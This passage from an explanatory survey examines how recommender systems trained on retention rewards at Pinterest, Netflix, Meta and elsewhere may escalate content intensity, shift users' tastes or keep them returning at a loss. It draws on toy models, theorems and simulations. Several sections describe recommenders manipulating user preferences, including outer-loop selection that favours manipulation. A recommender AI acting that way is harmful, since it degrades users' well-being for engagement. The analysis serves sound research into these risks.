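Pinterest's engineers use the term "P2P (Pin to Pin) rabbit hole" for a chain of related Pins that a user explores by tapping. For example, someone enlarges a ramen recipe, scrolls down to a grid of similar Pins, enlarges one of those, and continues. The engineers treat this as a sign of interest. The chain may involve narrowing within a session, but the definition doesn't include intensity, and the chain ends when the session does.

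Their main reward is a discounted sum over the rest of the session, in which the first action after the recommendation counts in full and later ones count progressively less. Saves, downloads and screenshots earn points, but closeups, in which the user enlarges a Pin, do not. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and 1 point per rewarded action, a recommendation earns 0.9² + 0.9⁴ ≈ 1.47 points if Ana enlarges two Pins, saves one at the third step, enlarges another and downloads one at the fifth. It earns nothing if she enlarges fifty Pins without saving, downloading or screenshotting any. The reward therefore favours sessions in which she keeps Pins over sessions that are merely long, although a longer session still gives her more chances to save something.

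Shallow closeups receive a negative reward. In these, a user enlarges a Pin, leaves it almost at once and does nothing significant afterwards. The time limit is one second for regular ("core") users and half a second for others. RLUR, Kuaishou's system, has no comparable penalty for videos that disappoint people. But a quick exit is a sign of disappointment rather than distress, and an upsetting image that a user stares at for ten seconds incurs no penalty.

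The third reward encourages what Pinterest calls use-case adoption by doubling the weight of training examples in which a user engages with a Pin unlike any of their established interests. Of the three, it works most directly against narrowing.

Pinterest uses these signals without reinforcement learning. Its ranking model learns to predict the session reward and the penalty alongside clicks and saves, and Pinterest orders Pins by a weighted sum of the predictions. Engineers choose the weights to hold immediate engagement steady while improving measures related to retention.

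### Results on Pinterest

The home-feed experiments each ran for three to four weeks on 1.5% of traffic.

| Reward | Successful sessions, core users | Successful sessions, others | Time spent, core users | Time spent, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
| Shallow-closeup penalty | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| Use-case adoption | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

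A "successful" session is one with at least one action such as a save, a search or a closeup, so the measure rises with activity whether or not the user benefits. The session reward also raised weekly active users by 0.1%, and a similar reward in the system that ranks notifications raised them by 0.11%. These results are randomised, so they are better evidence that the rewards can bring people back than the pivot-day correlations are, but they don't establish that longer sessions were the reason.

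Time spent rose in every row, but other results suggest that quality did not suffer. Under the shallow-closeup penalty, people hid and reported fewer Pins. Under use-case adoption, the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. Pinterest also applied a penalty like the shallow-closeup one, with a two-second limit, to the related-Pins ranking itself. This penalised bad steps in the "rabbit hole" and made sessions longer than five minutes 0.70% more common. None of the tests measured whether the Pins within a topic became more intense.

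### Other signs that someone will return

An earlier Pinterest project chose a proxy closer to a return visit. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) rewarded Pins that people saved and later went back to. Scrolling past a saved Pin could be accidental, so the team counted it only on the day of the save. They counted taps on the Pin, which are more deliberate, for a week. About 9% of saves led to a tap within that week.

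People who revisited sooner were active on more days over the following month. Jiang and colleagues warn that early revisits may not cause this, since active people may come back sooner anyway. They tested the revisit reward on 24 million users for two months, and it raised the number of active users by 0.1%. They also found that people were more likely to revisit aesthetically pleasing topics. Rewarding revisits could therefore favour attractive topics over useful ones that people need to see only once.

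In *Retentive Relevance*, a Meta study, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked users of a large social media platform, straight after a video, how likely they were to return for more posts like it. They added about 64,000 answers from 18 countries to a model that already used people's past activity to predict whether they would return the next day, and the model's AUC rose from 0.830 to 0.860. A different survey asked whether the video had been worth the viewer's time. Adding those answers left the AUC almost unchanged, at 0.828, even though the two kinds of answer were correlated (r = 0.63).

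Since most viewers never see a survey, Meta trained a model to predict how any user would answer about any video. The ranking system promoted a video when the predicted chance of a positive answer exceeded 0.76 and demoted it when that chance was below 0.38. In a 14-day test on the platform, this return-based proxy raised sessions per user by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. It also reduced reported content by 1.36% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues note that a test this short can't establish longer-run value to users.

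### Monthly renewal at Netflix

Renewal is a much slower signal than a daily return. A free app can record whether a user came back about 30 times a month, while a monthly subscriber makes one renewal decision. Many subscribers would stay or leave whatever the recommender did, and others cancel because of the price or because a favourite series has ended. Experiments shorter than a billing cycle may miss the renewal decision.

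A member who watches two films a month and keeps paying brings in as much subscription revenue as one on the same plan who watches every night. Rewarding only renewal would therefore encourage heavier use less directly than rewarding short return times does. It would also count members who had merely forgotten to cancel as successes.

Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for recommender systems*, argue that satisfaction at Netflix, a monthly service, is closely tied to whether members stay, so an increase in retention measures a recommender's value. Netflix still trains on proxies, and *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) lists plays and thumbs (members' ratings) among them. Plays measure use and thumbs measure approval, so training on plays can reward heavier viewing even though renewal does not.

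Netflix describes its method in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024). Pan and colleagues treat recommendation as a contextual bandit, a simpler relative of reinforcement learning in which the system makes a choice and collects a reward but doesn't plan a sequence of choices. The reward must therefore contain all the information about the long term. They calculate it from several responses, such as whether a member plays a show, finishes it and gives it a thumbs-up. A reward based on clicks alone would be simpler, but they warn that pursuing clicks too hard can promote clickbait and harm long-term satisfaction.

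Some responses take weeks to arrive, so Netflix predicts them. Suppose a play is worth 1 point, finishing the series 2 and a thumbs-up 1. Ana has watched three episodes, and a model gives her a 40% chance of finishing and a 20% chance of leaving a thumbs-up. Today's training reward is 1 + (0.4 × 2) + (0.2 × 1) = 2. The estimate improves as she watches more. Engineers repeatedly propose a better reward, define it, train a policy on it and test the policy on members.

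*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) applies these rewards to a recommender built on a large language model, which reads a member's history as text and scores every title in the catalogue. Li and colleagues warn that training on raw viewing histories could lead the model to recommend too much binge-watching at the expense of discovery. They therefore use separate reward models. Some give more credit to viewing that tended to precede return visits, wider exploration or sustained engagement in past data. Others balance films, series, games and live events for business reasons.

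These credits act as weights on the training examples:

loss = −w₁ log p₁ − w₂ log p₂ − …

where p is the probability the model gave to the title the member actually chose, and w is the credit for that choice. If the model had given two choices a 10% chance each, both would contribute 2.3 to the loss at equal weight. With credits of 2 and 0.5, they contribute 4.6 and 1.15, so training adjusts the model more to predict choices of the first type. Reinforcement learning brought further gains in early trials, but Netflix judged it too costly to train for now.

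GenRec ran on about 10% of Netflix's traffic for four weeks and improved the company's core measure, which Li and colleagues do not identify, by a statistically significant 0.006%. The test compared the whole system with its predecessor, so it can't show how much the long-term rewards contributed. GenRec doesn't plan sequences, so planned escalation is as unlikely as with RLUR, but it could still favour intense series if the people who watched them had tended to stay.

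### Churn on a job-matching site

A recommender can be trained to reduce churn without seeking out more gripping content. Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job-matching site, recommends candidates to recruiters, who can send them "scout" messages. Its existing system ranked candidates by the chance of a message multiplied by the chance of a reply, so recruiters kept seeing people who were already popular. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026) found in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* that candidates with very few recent matches were much more likely to leave, while further matches made little difference to those who already had several.

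The number of recent scout messages a candidate had received served as the proxy for churn risk. Candidates with fewer than three got a bonus, provided that their original score was above a minimum. The bonus shrank each time a candidate appeared near the top of a recruiter's list, so that attention didn't just shift to another small group.

The team randomly assigned about 6,000 recruiters to the old or new ranking for four weeks in late 2025 and tracked about 41,000 records of candidates those recruiters saw. It counted a candidate as churned if they did not log in during the test. The odds of churn were 4.3% lower under the new ranking (odds ratio 0.957, p = 0.128). If 20% of candidates had churned under the old ranking, 19.3% would have churned under the new one. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly a 10% fall in the odds to a 1% rise, so the result is inconclusive.

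Some candidates appeared to recruiters in both groups, which makes the comparison less clear. Among those seen by only one group, the estimate was similar (0.948) but less certain. The estimates were more favourable for candidates with fewer than three earlier messages, whom the bonus was meant to help, but these differences were not significant either. The team found no sign that more companies left. On a job site, too, someone who has just found work may stop logging in, so this measure of churn can count people who found jobs along with those who left disappointed.

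### How a proxy fails

Pinterest's shallow-closeup penalty failed on its first launch, when engineers set the limit at one second for everyone. Overall home-feed figures improved, but longer measurement showed falling retention and engagement among less regular users. These users' chance of going on to save or click rose sharply after about half a second, so the system had been penalising Pins that interested them. It had also drawn activity away from other parts of the app, which the home-feed figures did not cover. Setting separate limits for different groups of users corrected the problem.

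A proxy can also fail because the model optimising it improves. Steck and colleagues explain that a short-term measure may track long-term satisfaction only within a certain range, and that a more powerful model trained on the wrong objective will optimise that objective more accurately. Suppose that, among the films Netflix usually recommends, the ones most people start are also the ones most people enjoy. A simple model that maximises plays will choose popular films and do little harm. A stronger model may learn to recommend thrillers with misleading artwork that many people start and abandon. Plays would then rise while satisfaction fell, even though the two had risen together in the earlier data.

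Pan and colleagues report that improved models often score better on past data but then produce flat or even negative results with real members, usually because the proxy is not fully aligned with long-term satisfaction. They revise the proxy until the live results improve as well. The final test of a proxy is therefore the live experiment, which can only detect harms that emerge while it is running.

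The specialists consulted by Sigerson and colleagues thought that early gains rarely turn into later losses. But they expected such reversals in some areas, including changes to content quality, where rabbit holes would matter most. Facebook removed some quality safeguards, chiefly those against clickbait and pages crammed with advertisements, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years it was less active. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of the comparison group. The early figures alone would have supported removing the safeguards and ending the demotion.

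In both cases, the longer test favoured the better material. But these tests measured activity and watch time, so they would not have exposed content that kept people coming back while making them worse off. Mathematical models show when rewarding return visits would favour such content.

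## Mathematical models: when a reward for returning favours stronger content

A very small model with invented numbers shows how a reward for returning can favour stronger content. At each session, a recommender shows Ana either mild or intense videos, and its reward is the chance that she returns within a day. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, a paper from Pinterest, defines its ideal retention objective similarly, as a discounted sum of ones and zeros that record whether the user returns within a set window.

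Ana is either "normal" or "habituated", meaning that she has grown used to intense videos and finds mild ones dull.

| Ana's state | Videos shown | Chance she returns within a day | Her next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Mild | 0.80 | Normal |
| Normal | Intense | 0.75 | Habituated |
| Habituated | Intense | 0.90 | Habituated |
| Habituated | Mild | 0.50 | Normal |

When Ana is normal, a myopic recommender compares 0.80 with 0.75 and stays mild. A far-sighted one compares the discounted totals:

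always mild: 0.80/(1 − γ)

escalate and stay intense: 0.75 + γ × 0.90/(1 − γ)

The second total is larger whenever γ exceeds 1/3. At γ = 0.95 it is 17.85, compared with 16.0 for staying mild. The recommender loses 0.05 once and gains 0.10 at every later session. A γ of 1/3 gives very little weight to future rewards, since a reward two sessions ahead counts for only a ninth of its value. Kuaishou's RLUR uses a discount factor of 0.95 from one session to the next, far above the threshold.

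The result depends mostly on the habituated users' return rate of 0.90. As γ approaches 1, the loss at the first step stops mattering, and escalation is worthwhile only if habituated users return more often than normal users do on mild videos. If habituated users returned at a rate of 0.80 or less, no discount factor would make escalation worthwhile.

The model also produces stickiness, meaning that once Ana is habituated, the recommender keeps showing her intense videos. Switching to mild ones would cut her chance of returning from 0.90 to 0.50 and lead to a state in which she returns less often, so no value of γ makes the switch worthwhile. Even the myopic recommender, which would not start the escalation, keeps showing intense videos to a user who arrives already habituated.

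### Harms that do not make people leave

Suppose now that a habituated user quits for good with probability q after each intense session, once that session's reward has been counted. The value of having a habituated user falls to 0.90/(1 − γ(1 − q)). At γ = 0.95, escalation is no longer the better policy once q exceeds about 0.64%. At that rate, a user quits after about 157 intense sessions on average, or five months of daily visits.

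| γ | Always mild | Escalate, nobody quits | Escalation stops paying when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | Never pays |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.65 | 5.9% |
| 0.95 | 16.0 | 17.85 | 0.64% |
| 0.99 | 80.0 | 89.85 | 0.13% |

A long horizon therefore makes escalation attractive, but it also gives more weight to losing people permanently. At γ = 0.95, in the narrow band from 0.64% to 0.77%, the recommender would neither begin an escalation nor reverse one already under way.

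A reward for returning discourages only harms that make people leave. If Ana loses an hour's sleep every night because of the intense videos but still comes back, every number in both tables stays the same.

The habituated state resembles an idea in economic theories of addiction, which assume that past consumption increases the pull of consuming more (reinforcement) and makes the same amount less satisfying (tolerance). *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) applies such a theory to short videos, with a stock of "addiction capital" that builds up as people watch. But it measures what users gain from predicted clicks and the share of each video watched, so it can't separate benefit from compulsion. It also deals with how much people watch, so it is more relevant to heavier use than to escalation.

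### People who watch more than they want to

The invented model has no term for whether Ana is glad she came. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) add one in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* by modelling the user as two systems. An impulsive "system 1" reacts to the item on the screen, and a far-sighted "system 2" decides whether a visit is worthwhile. They treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones.

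Three properties of the content determine what happens:

- **Value** (v) is the average benefit of an item to system 2, compared with W, the benefit of doing something else.
- **Span** (s) is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- **Moreishness** (m) is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next one automatically.

A session has two phases. Until system 2 has had enough, each item brings a net benefit of v − W. After that, the user stays only as long as system 1 keeps going, and each extra item costs W. Adding the two phases gives

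expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − s) − mW/(1 − m)

expected session length = 1/(1 − s) + m/(1 − m)

and if the expected benefit is negative, system 2 doesn't open the app at all. With v = 2, W = 1 and s = 0.9, moreishness has the following effect.

| Moreishness | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

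As moreishness increases, session length almost doubles and then drops to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises session length leaves the user with a benefit of exactly zero. A platform that measured only session length could not predict the drop, because better content can also lengthen sessions. With no moreishness and a span of about 0.947, sessions would also average 19 items, but the benefit would be 19 instead of 1.

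If the more moreish videos are also more valuable, benefit can rise with moreishness before it falls. Maximising session length still pushes moreishness past the point where benefit peaks, and benefit again ends at zero.

Because system 2 controls whether the user visits, rewarding returns would rule out the bottom row of the table. But the user comes back at a moreishness of both 0 and 0.9, so the reward would be the same for a benefit of 10 as for a benefit of 1. Ruling out the bottom row also requires self-knowledge, because system 2 has to foresee how long system 1 will keep the session going. Someone who underestimates this every evening would keep returning at a loss. The model also leaves out habituation. Kleinberg and colleagues note that in theories of addiction, unlike in their model, past consumption can change what a person gets from the next item.

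Users can also try to train the recommender themselves, and *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how much this demands of them. In this version, system 2 decides whether to start on a recommendation, and system 1 decides how long to continue. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose she plays 20 songs in a row whenever she accepts the singer and five whenever she accepts calm music. An algorithm that maximises listening will keep offering the singer unless she accepts those offers less than a quarter of the time (5/20 = 0.25).

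Refusing means giving up music she would have enjoyed somewhat, in exchange for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that users can steer the algorithm only if they plan beyond a critical horizon; otherwise they end up serving its objective. The horizon can be long, so one explanation for stickiness is that removing a topic takes more patience than most people have. A small signal that takes effort and brings no other benefit, such as an extra click, shortens the horizon considerably.

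### The best case for retention

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model people either visit or stay away, whereas real users visit more or less often. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, in *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), argue that the timing of those visits can reveal what session length hides. The team, at Meta, assumes that each session temporarily raises the rate at which the user comes back, through both impulse and benefit:

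boost after time t = α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t)

Here α₁ is the expected number of extra visits that the session triggers through impulse, and α₂ is the number it triggers through benefit. β₁ and β₂ set how quickly each effect fades, and β₁ is larger, so impulse fades faster. The user's total visiting rate is a base rate plus what remains of the boosts from all past sessions.

In most of the team's tests, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. Suppose time is in days and both αs are 0.4. Straight after a session, impulse adds 1.6 visits a day to the rate and benefit adds 0.4. The two contributions are equal after about 11 hours, and a day after the session impulse adds only 0.03 while benefit still adds 0.15. A video therefore looks moreish if it brings Ana back three times that evening and never again, and useful if it still makes her more likely to visit the next day.

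Agarwal and colleagues prove that, given enough data, a platform can recover both effects from visit times and a record of what each session contained. It could then rank items by their estimated benefit. The proof requires the effects to fade at different speeds and the sessions to be varied enough to reveal the user's tastes. It also assumes that what a session contains doesn't depend on when the user visited before. A recommender trained on retention would often break this assumption, because it adjusts the feed in response to past behaviour.

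The mathematics separates a fast effect from a slow one, but it can't show that the slow one is a benefit. The team assumes it is, reasoning that people tire of content that only makes them want more, and explicitly leaves long-term addiction out of the model. The model therefore excludes the habituated Ana, who returns at 0.90 indefinitely, and the method would probably credit her intense videos with lasting benefit.

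The evidence so far comes from synthetic data generated by the model itself. When the two effects faded at the same speed, the estimates of the user's tastes were very poor. One test used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions for a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions, so a real platform would have to pool data from people with similar behaviour, as the team suggests.

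Even if every assumption held, the result would support using returns to estimate benefit, which is different from maximising returns. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could raise its number of daily users by making each session so engaging that impulse alone brings people back. A reward for short return times, like RLUR's, is especially vulnerable to this because it gives the most reward to returns in the hours when impulse is strongest. Returns after a week or a month would be a safer signal in this model, though a slower one.

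### Tastes that move towards the feed

Both two-system models keep the user's tastes fixed. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, let them move. They represent a person's preferences p and an item x as arrows of length 1. The overlap between the arrows, written p·x, measures how much the person likes the item, from −1 to +1. After each item, preferences change to

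p + η(p·x)x, rescaled to length 1

where η sets how impressionable the person is. People move towards what they like and away from what they dislike.

If a runner's liking for racing clips starts at 0.5 and η = 0.1, it rises to 0.54 after one clip, 0.83 after ten, and 0.97 after twenty. Dean and Morgenstern prove that repeatedly showing a person any item they like at all makes their preferences converge to that item. A recommender can therefore get high ratings almost trivially by finding something the user mildly likes and continuing to show it. The total shortfall from perfect ratings stays below a fixed limit however long the process runs.

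They also show that a recommender could keep a user's preferences roughly unchanged by randomising among items whose effects on those preferences cancel out, if the catalogue is varied enough. To do this, the system needs to know the user's initial tastes. They give conditions under which it can learn these from the user's reactions, even though each recommendation used to learn them changes the user's tastes slightly.

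This theorem describes narrowing, which becomes escalation only if the repeated item is more intense than what the person liked before. Nothing in the model favours an intense item over a mild one that the person likes equally. It would favour the intense item if that item led to a higher return rate, as in the invented example. The model also leaves out boredom, which Dean and Morgenstern note would counteract narrowing.

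Users may notice the drift and resist it. In the model in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a person who always clicks drifts towards the recommended opinions. Someone who clicks less and less drifts back to their original view, but eventually stops using the platform. For people who care enough about the drift, withdrawing is the better choice. A retention reward would count that choice as a failure. The system could respond by influencing people less or by finding content that is harder to give up, and it would be rewarded for either response if it kept people returning.

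### Penalties for harm

An obvious remedy is to subtract points for harm, and this works in the invented model. At γ = 0.95, subtracting more than 0.0925 points for every intense session means that escalation no longer increases the recommender's total discounted reward. But the penalty requires a way to measure intensity, and researchers have not agreed on one.

Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, found a less obvious difficulty. In their model the platform has already filtered out harmful items, but users can still find them elsewhere. At each step a user either clicks on a recommendation, with probability c, or looks for something independently. A fixed share h of those independent choices is harmful. With a penalty of weight λ, the system maximises

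c − λ(1 − c)h = (1 + λh)c − λh

If tastes never change, h is constant, so the only way to raise this score is to raise c. The best policy is then to show the items most likely to earn a click, whether λ is 0 or 100. A company could add a heavy harm penalty and report it without changing its feed at all.

The penalty starts to matter once recommendations change tastes. Permitted videos that resemble harmful ones may increase a user's appetite for the harmful ones, which raises h. Chee and colleagues prove that one natural method can do arbitrarily badly. It finds the best recommendations for the user's current tastes, calculates the tastes those recommendations would produce, and repeats. It can do badly because each round treats tastes as fixed and so ignores λ.

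Their own method calculates how a small change in the recommendations would alter the tastes the user eventually settles on. They tried it on simulated users built from film ratings, and counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated any aspect of it "severe". For action films, the chance of a harmful choice was 5.5%, compared with 7.1% under a policy that treated tastes as fixed, and clicks rose as well. For fantasy films, it did no better on harm than the alternating method it was meant to improve on.

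The result that penalties change nothing applies to harm outside the platform. If harmful items remain in the feed, a penalty on showing them can change the ranking directly, provided the system can recognise them.

### Breaks that sustain use

User fatigue gives a recommender that optimises for long-term retention a reason to hold back. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2022) models this with ecologists' predator-prey equations, treating visits as the predators and interest as the prey. High interest brings more visits, frequent visits reduce interest, and visits then fall until interest recovers. Replacing some recommendations with suggestions to take a break lets interest recover sooner.

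Let b be the share of recommendations that the system replaces with a suggested break. Let k be the rate at which a visiting habit fades by itself, divided by the strength with which recommendations reinforce it. The long-run visiting rate is then proportional to

[1/(1 − b)] × [1 − k/(1 − b)]

and is highest at b = 1 − 2k, or at zero if that is negative. For a user with k = 0.25, the best policy replaces half of all recommendations with breaks, and the visiting rate is a third higher than it would be without any. For a user with k = 0.4, the best share is a fifth and the gain is about 4%. At k = 0.5 or above, breaks only reduce visits. The people who get the most breaks are those on whom recommendations have the strongest hold.

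On simulated users built from film ratings, the learned break schedule raised long-run engagement by about 6%. A simple rule that suggested a break once use passed a threshold barely improved on having no breaks, even though the researchers picked the threshold with hindsight. A slightly lower threshold reduced engagement.

Saig and Rosenfeld present breaks as a way to protect well-being, and in their model well-being and long-run use largely coincide. But the system suggests a break only when it predicts that the break will increase use. A user who would sleep better with breaks but wouldn't visit more often gets none. By the definitions used here, a successful policy of this kind produces heavier use.

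### Would a short-sighted recommender be safer?

In the invented model, escalation begins only when γ exceeds 1/3, so one proposal is to keep recommenders myopic. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the same structure. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and the first attempt to draw him in gives the system a reward of −100. Once he believes them, each further attempt gives +100. Any system that looks more than two steps ahead and scores each step by Bob's feelings at the time will convert him.

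The example also shows why it is hard to write down a better goal. Bob would never want to see such material before his conversion but would always want it afterwards, so no policy is best by both standards. Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences is also a problem, because it would lead the system to keep existing believers convinced. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

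Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) explain in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that myopia is meant to keep the incentive to change users hidden from the learner. Changing users may still raise the system's future score, but a learner that never receives the later reward cannot learn this.

However, a myopic system can show users fewer items they like. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) describes a platform whose users leave at the first item they dislike. Half of them like category A 95% of the time and category B 79% of the time. The others like A 10% of the time and B 81% of the time. The platform can't tell the groups apart at the start. A myopic system always shows B, which has the better average, and users like 4.01 items on average before leaving. Always showing A raises this to 9.55. In other cases the gap can be arbitrarily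 large.

The gain is very uneven. Users in the first group like 19 items instead of about 4, while those in the second leave almost at once and like 0.11 items instead of about 4. The paper measures welfare by likes, so it would also count a habituated user's likes as welfare.

Myopia is also difficult to guarantee. Krueger and colleagues tested whether learners trained to maximise only immediate reward would nevertheless act to increase later reward. A simple predictor trained in the ordinary way did not. The problem appeared when they added an outer loop that trained several learners side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Because this selection reflected long-run results, it favoured learners that happened to change their surroundings in ways that increased their reward. In a simulated news feed, recommenders trained with the outer loop shifted users'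 interests earlier, faster and further than those trained without it. Moving the learners between environments removed the problem in the simple tests but not in the news feed.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that when a company repeatedly retrains and tunes a short-term system, this outer loop may push the system towards long-term manipulation if that raises profits. Netflix's recommender, for example, doesn't plan a sequence of recommendations, but its engineers keep revising the reward until live results with members improve. This pressure is probably weaker than direct training on retention, because engineers compare a limited number of versions while a reinforcement learner adjusts its policy continually. Still, a company can select for long-term effects even when its code sets the discount factor to zero.

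The most direct objection is that myopic systems change people too. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model a user whose interest in an item rises with each click and falls each time they ignore it. They prove that, under mild conditions, interest in anything the system keeps showing eventually becomes extreme. This happens slowly even with random recommendations, and much faster with a greedy system that always shows whatever currently interests the user most. It happens fastest when the system picks the items whose appeal grows quickest, which is also the policy that maximises clicks over the long run. In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulations, a myopic recommender also shifted preferences, but less than one trained by reinforcement learning.

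One remedy that Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues propose is to keep adding new items and limit how often the system shows each one. This would help less if the user is interested in a whole category. For example, a platform can keep showing a teenager dieting videos even if each video is new.

The table shows when myopia helps in the invented model. It varies how often normal users return after their first intense session and how often habituated users return after later ones. Everything else stays the same, and no user quits permanently.

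| Return after first intense session | Return once habituated | Myopic recommender | Far-sighted recommender (γ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.90 | Stays mild | Escalates |
| 0.81 | 0.90 | Escalates | Escalates |
| 0.81 | 0.70 | Escalates | Stays mild |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | Stays mild | Stays mild |

Myopia prevents an escalation only if the first step lowers the immediate reward. If intense videos are more gripping from the start, the myopic recommender chooses them without planning ahead, and in the third row it is the only recommender that chooses them. Critics of long-horizon training are thinking of the first row, while its defenders are thinking of the third. We can't tell from the theorems which row describes more people.

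Another approach, described in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), trains a recommender over a long horizon but gives it no credit for clicks gained by changing the user's preferences. In a simulation this slowed the drift in preferences, but the paper concludes that removing the incentive isn't enough to ensure safety. A recommender trained this way can still change users' preferences by accident.

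The choice of reward may matter as much as the horizon. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) gives every option an enrichment score for its real worth to the user and a temptation score for its immediate appeal. Users choose by a weighted mixture of the two. The platform tries to maximise the enrichment of whatever users end up doing, including things outside the app.

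Suppose Ana gives enrichment a weight of 0.4 and temptation 0.6.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Ana's choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary on the app | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Travel series on the app | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Scrolling through another app | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Revising for an exam | 9 | 3 | 5.4 |

If she would otherwise be scrolling elsewhere, the platform should offer the travel series, because the documentary is too dull to attract her. If she would otherwise be revising, the travel series would draw her away from something better, so the platform should offer nothing, or the documentary, which she will ignore. A reward for use would favour the travel series on both evenings.

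Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform with this goal and full knowledge of the scores can choose the best recommendation one step at a time, without planning ahead. This is partly because their model assumes that today's viewing doesn't change tomorrow's tastes. In practice a platform would have to estimate the scores. Anwar and colleagues propose doing this by comparing what people choose with how they rate it afterwards, assuming that enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices.

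## Simulations and offline tests

A simulation runs a recommender on invented users. It can include more complicated tastes and learning algorithms than a mathematical model, which is usually small enough to solve on paper. It also lets researchers test a harmful policy without exposing anyone to it. Offline tests are simpler and use records of real people's choices to compare the lists that different algorithms would have produced.

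### What goes into a simulated user

*Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) describes each step of a simulation by the slate (the list of items on the screen), the user's choice from it, and a rating of the user's satisfaction. The recommender uses the history so far to generate a new slate, and the user model uses that slate to generate a choice and a rating. Repeating this builds a trajectory.

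Every user model needs a rule for how users choose. Models used to study preference shift also need a rule for how tastes change, and those used to study retention need one for when users leave and return. Xue and colleagues noted that widely used recommender simulators could not represent retention. They tested AURO, the successor to RLUR, on KuaiSim, a newer simulator that predicts departures and returns, as RLUR's simulator did.

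A simulation's result can depend on how its designers assume users' tastes change. In *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019), "chocolate" items always attract more immediate engagement than "kale", but chocolate reduces the user's long-term satisfaction and kale increases it. The best far-sighted policy serves kale to dissatisfied users and chocolate only once satisfaction is high. A long horizon leads to milder content here because the designers assumed that enticing content makes users less satisfied over time. If they had assumed that it makes users want more of it, as with the habituated Ana, a long horizon could have led to stronger content.

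*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) argues that simulation results depend critically on modelling choices. A simulation can therefore show that a mechanism is possible and how it works step by step, but not how often it operates on a real platform, because that depends on how many real users behave like the simulated ones.

### Learning how tastes change

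To avoid writing a rule for how tastes change by hand, Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network in 2022 to infer one from records of slates and choices. They tested it on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew, so that they could check its answers.

In their model, a user's preferences and the available items are directions on a circle. Engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the two: 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for an opposite. The chance of choosing an item is proportional to

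(item's share of the slate) × e^(β × engagement)

where β measures how consistently the user follows their tastes. If half the slate matches a user perfectly and half is at a right angle, a user with β = 1 picks a match 73% of the time and one with β = 4 picks it 98% of the time. The team made β depend on the user's tastes, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. Users near 270° are therefore the easiest to please. Everyone started at around 130°.

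The simulated users expect future feeds to resemble whatever was most common in the last slate, and they tend to adopt tastes that those feeds would satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

The network trained on 7,500 trajectories of ten steps each, without any data on preferences. At each step it estimated the user's preferences, and the choice formula converted that estimate into a forecast of the next choice. As training improved the forecasts, the preference estimates also improved, becoming nearly as accurate as those of a method that was given the true rule for how tastes change. The approach requires researchers to know roughly how people choose. Small errors in the choice formula did little damage, but larger ones did more.

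The team then trained recommenders with γ = 0.99 (long-horizon) and γ = 0 (myopic). They scored each recommender by the engagement its users' choices would earn under three sets of preferences: the ones users had at the time, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed on a random feed. The penalised recommender's reward weighted all three equally, while the others trained only on current preferences.

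| Engagement judged by | Long-horizon | Myopic | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.71 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.99 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | −1.09 | 2.01 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 9.69 | 16.05 |

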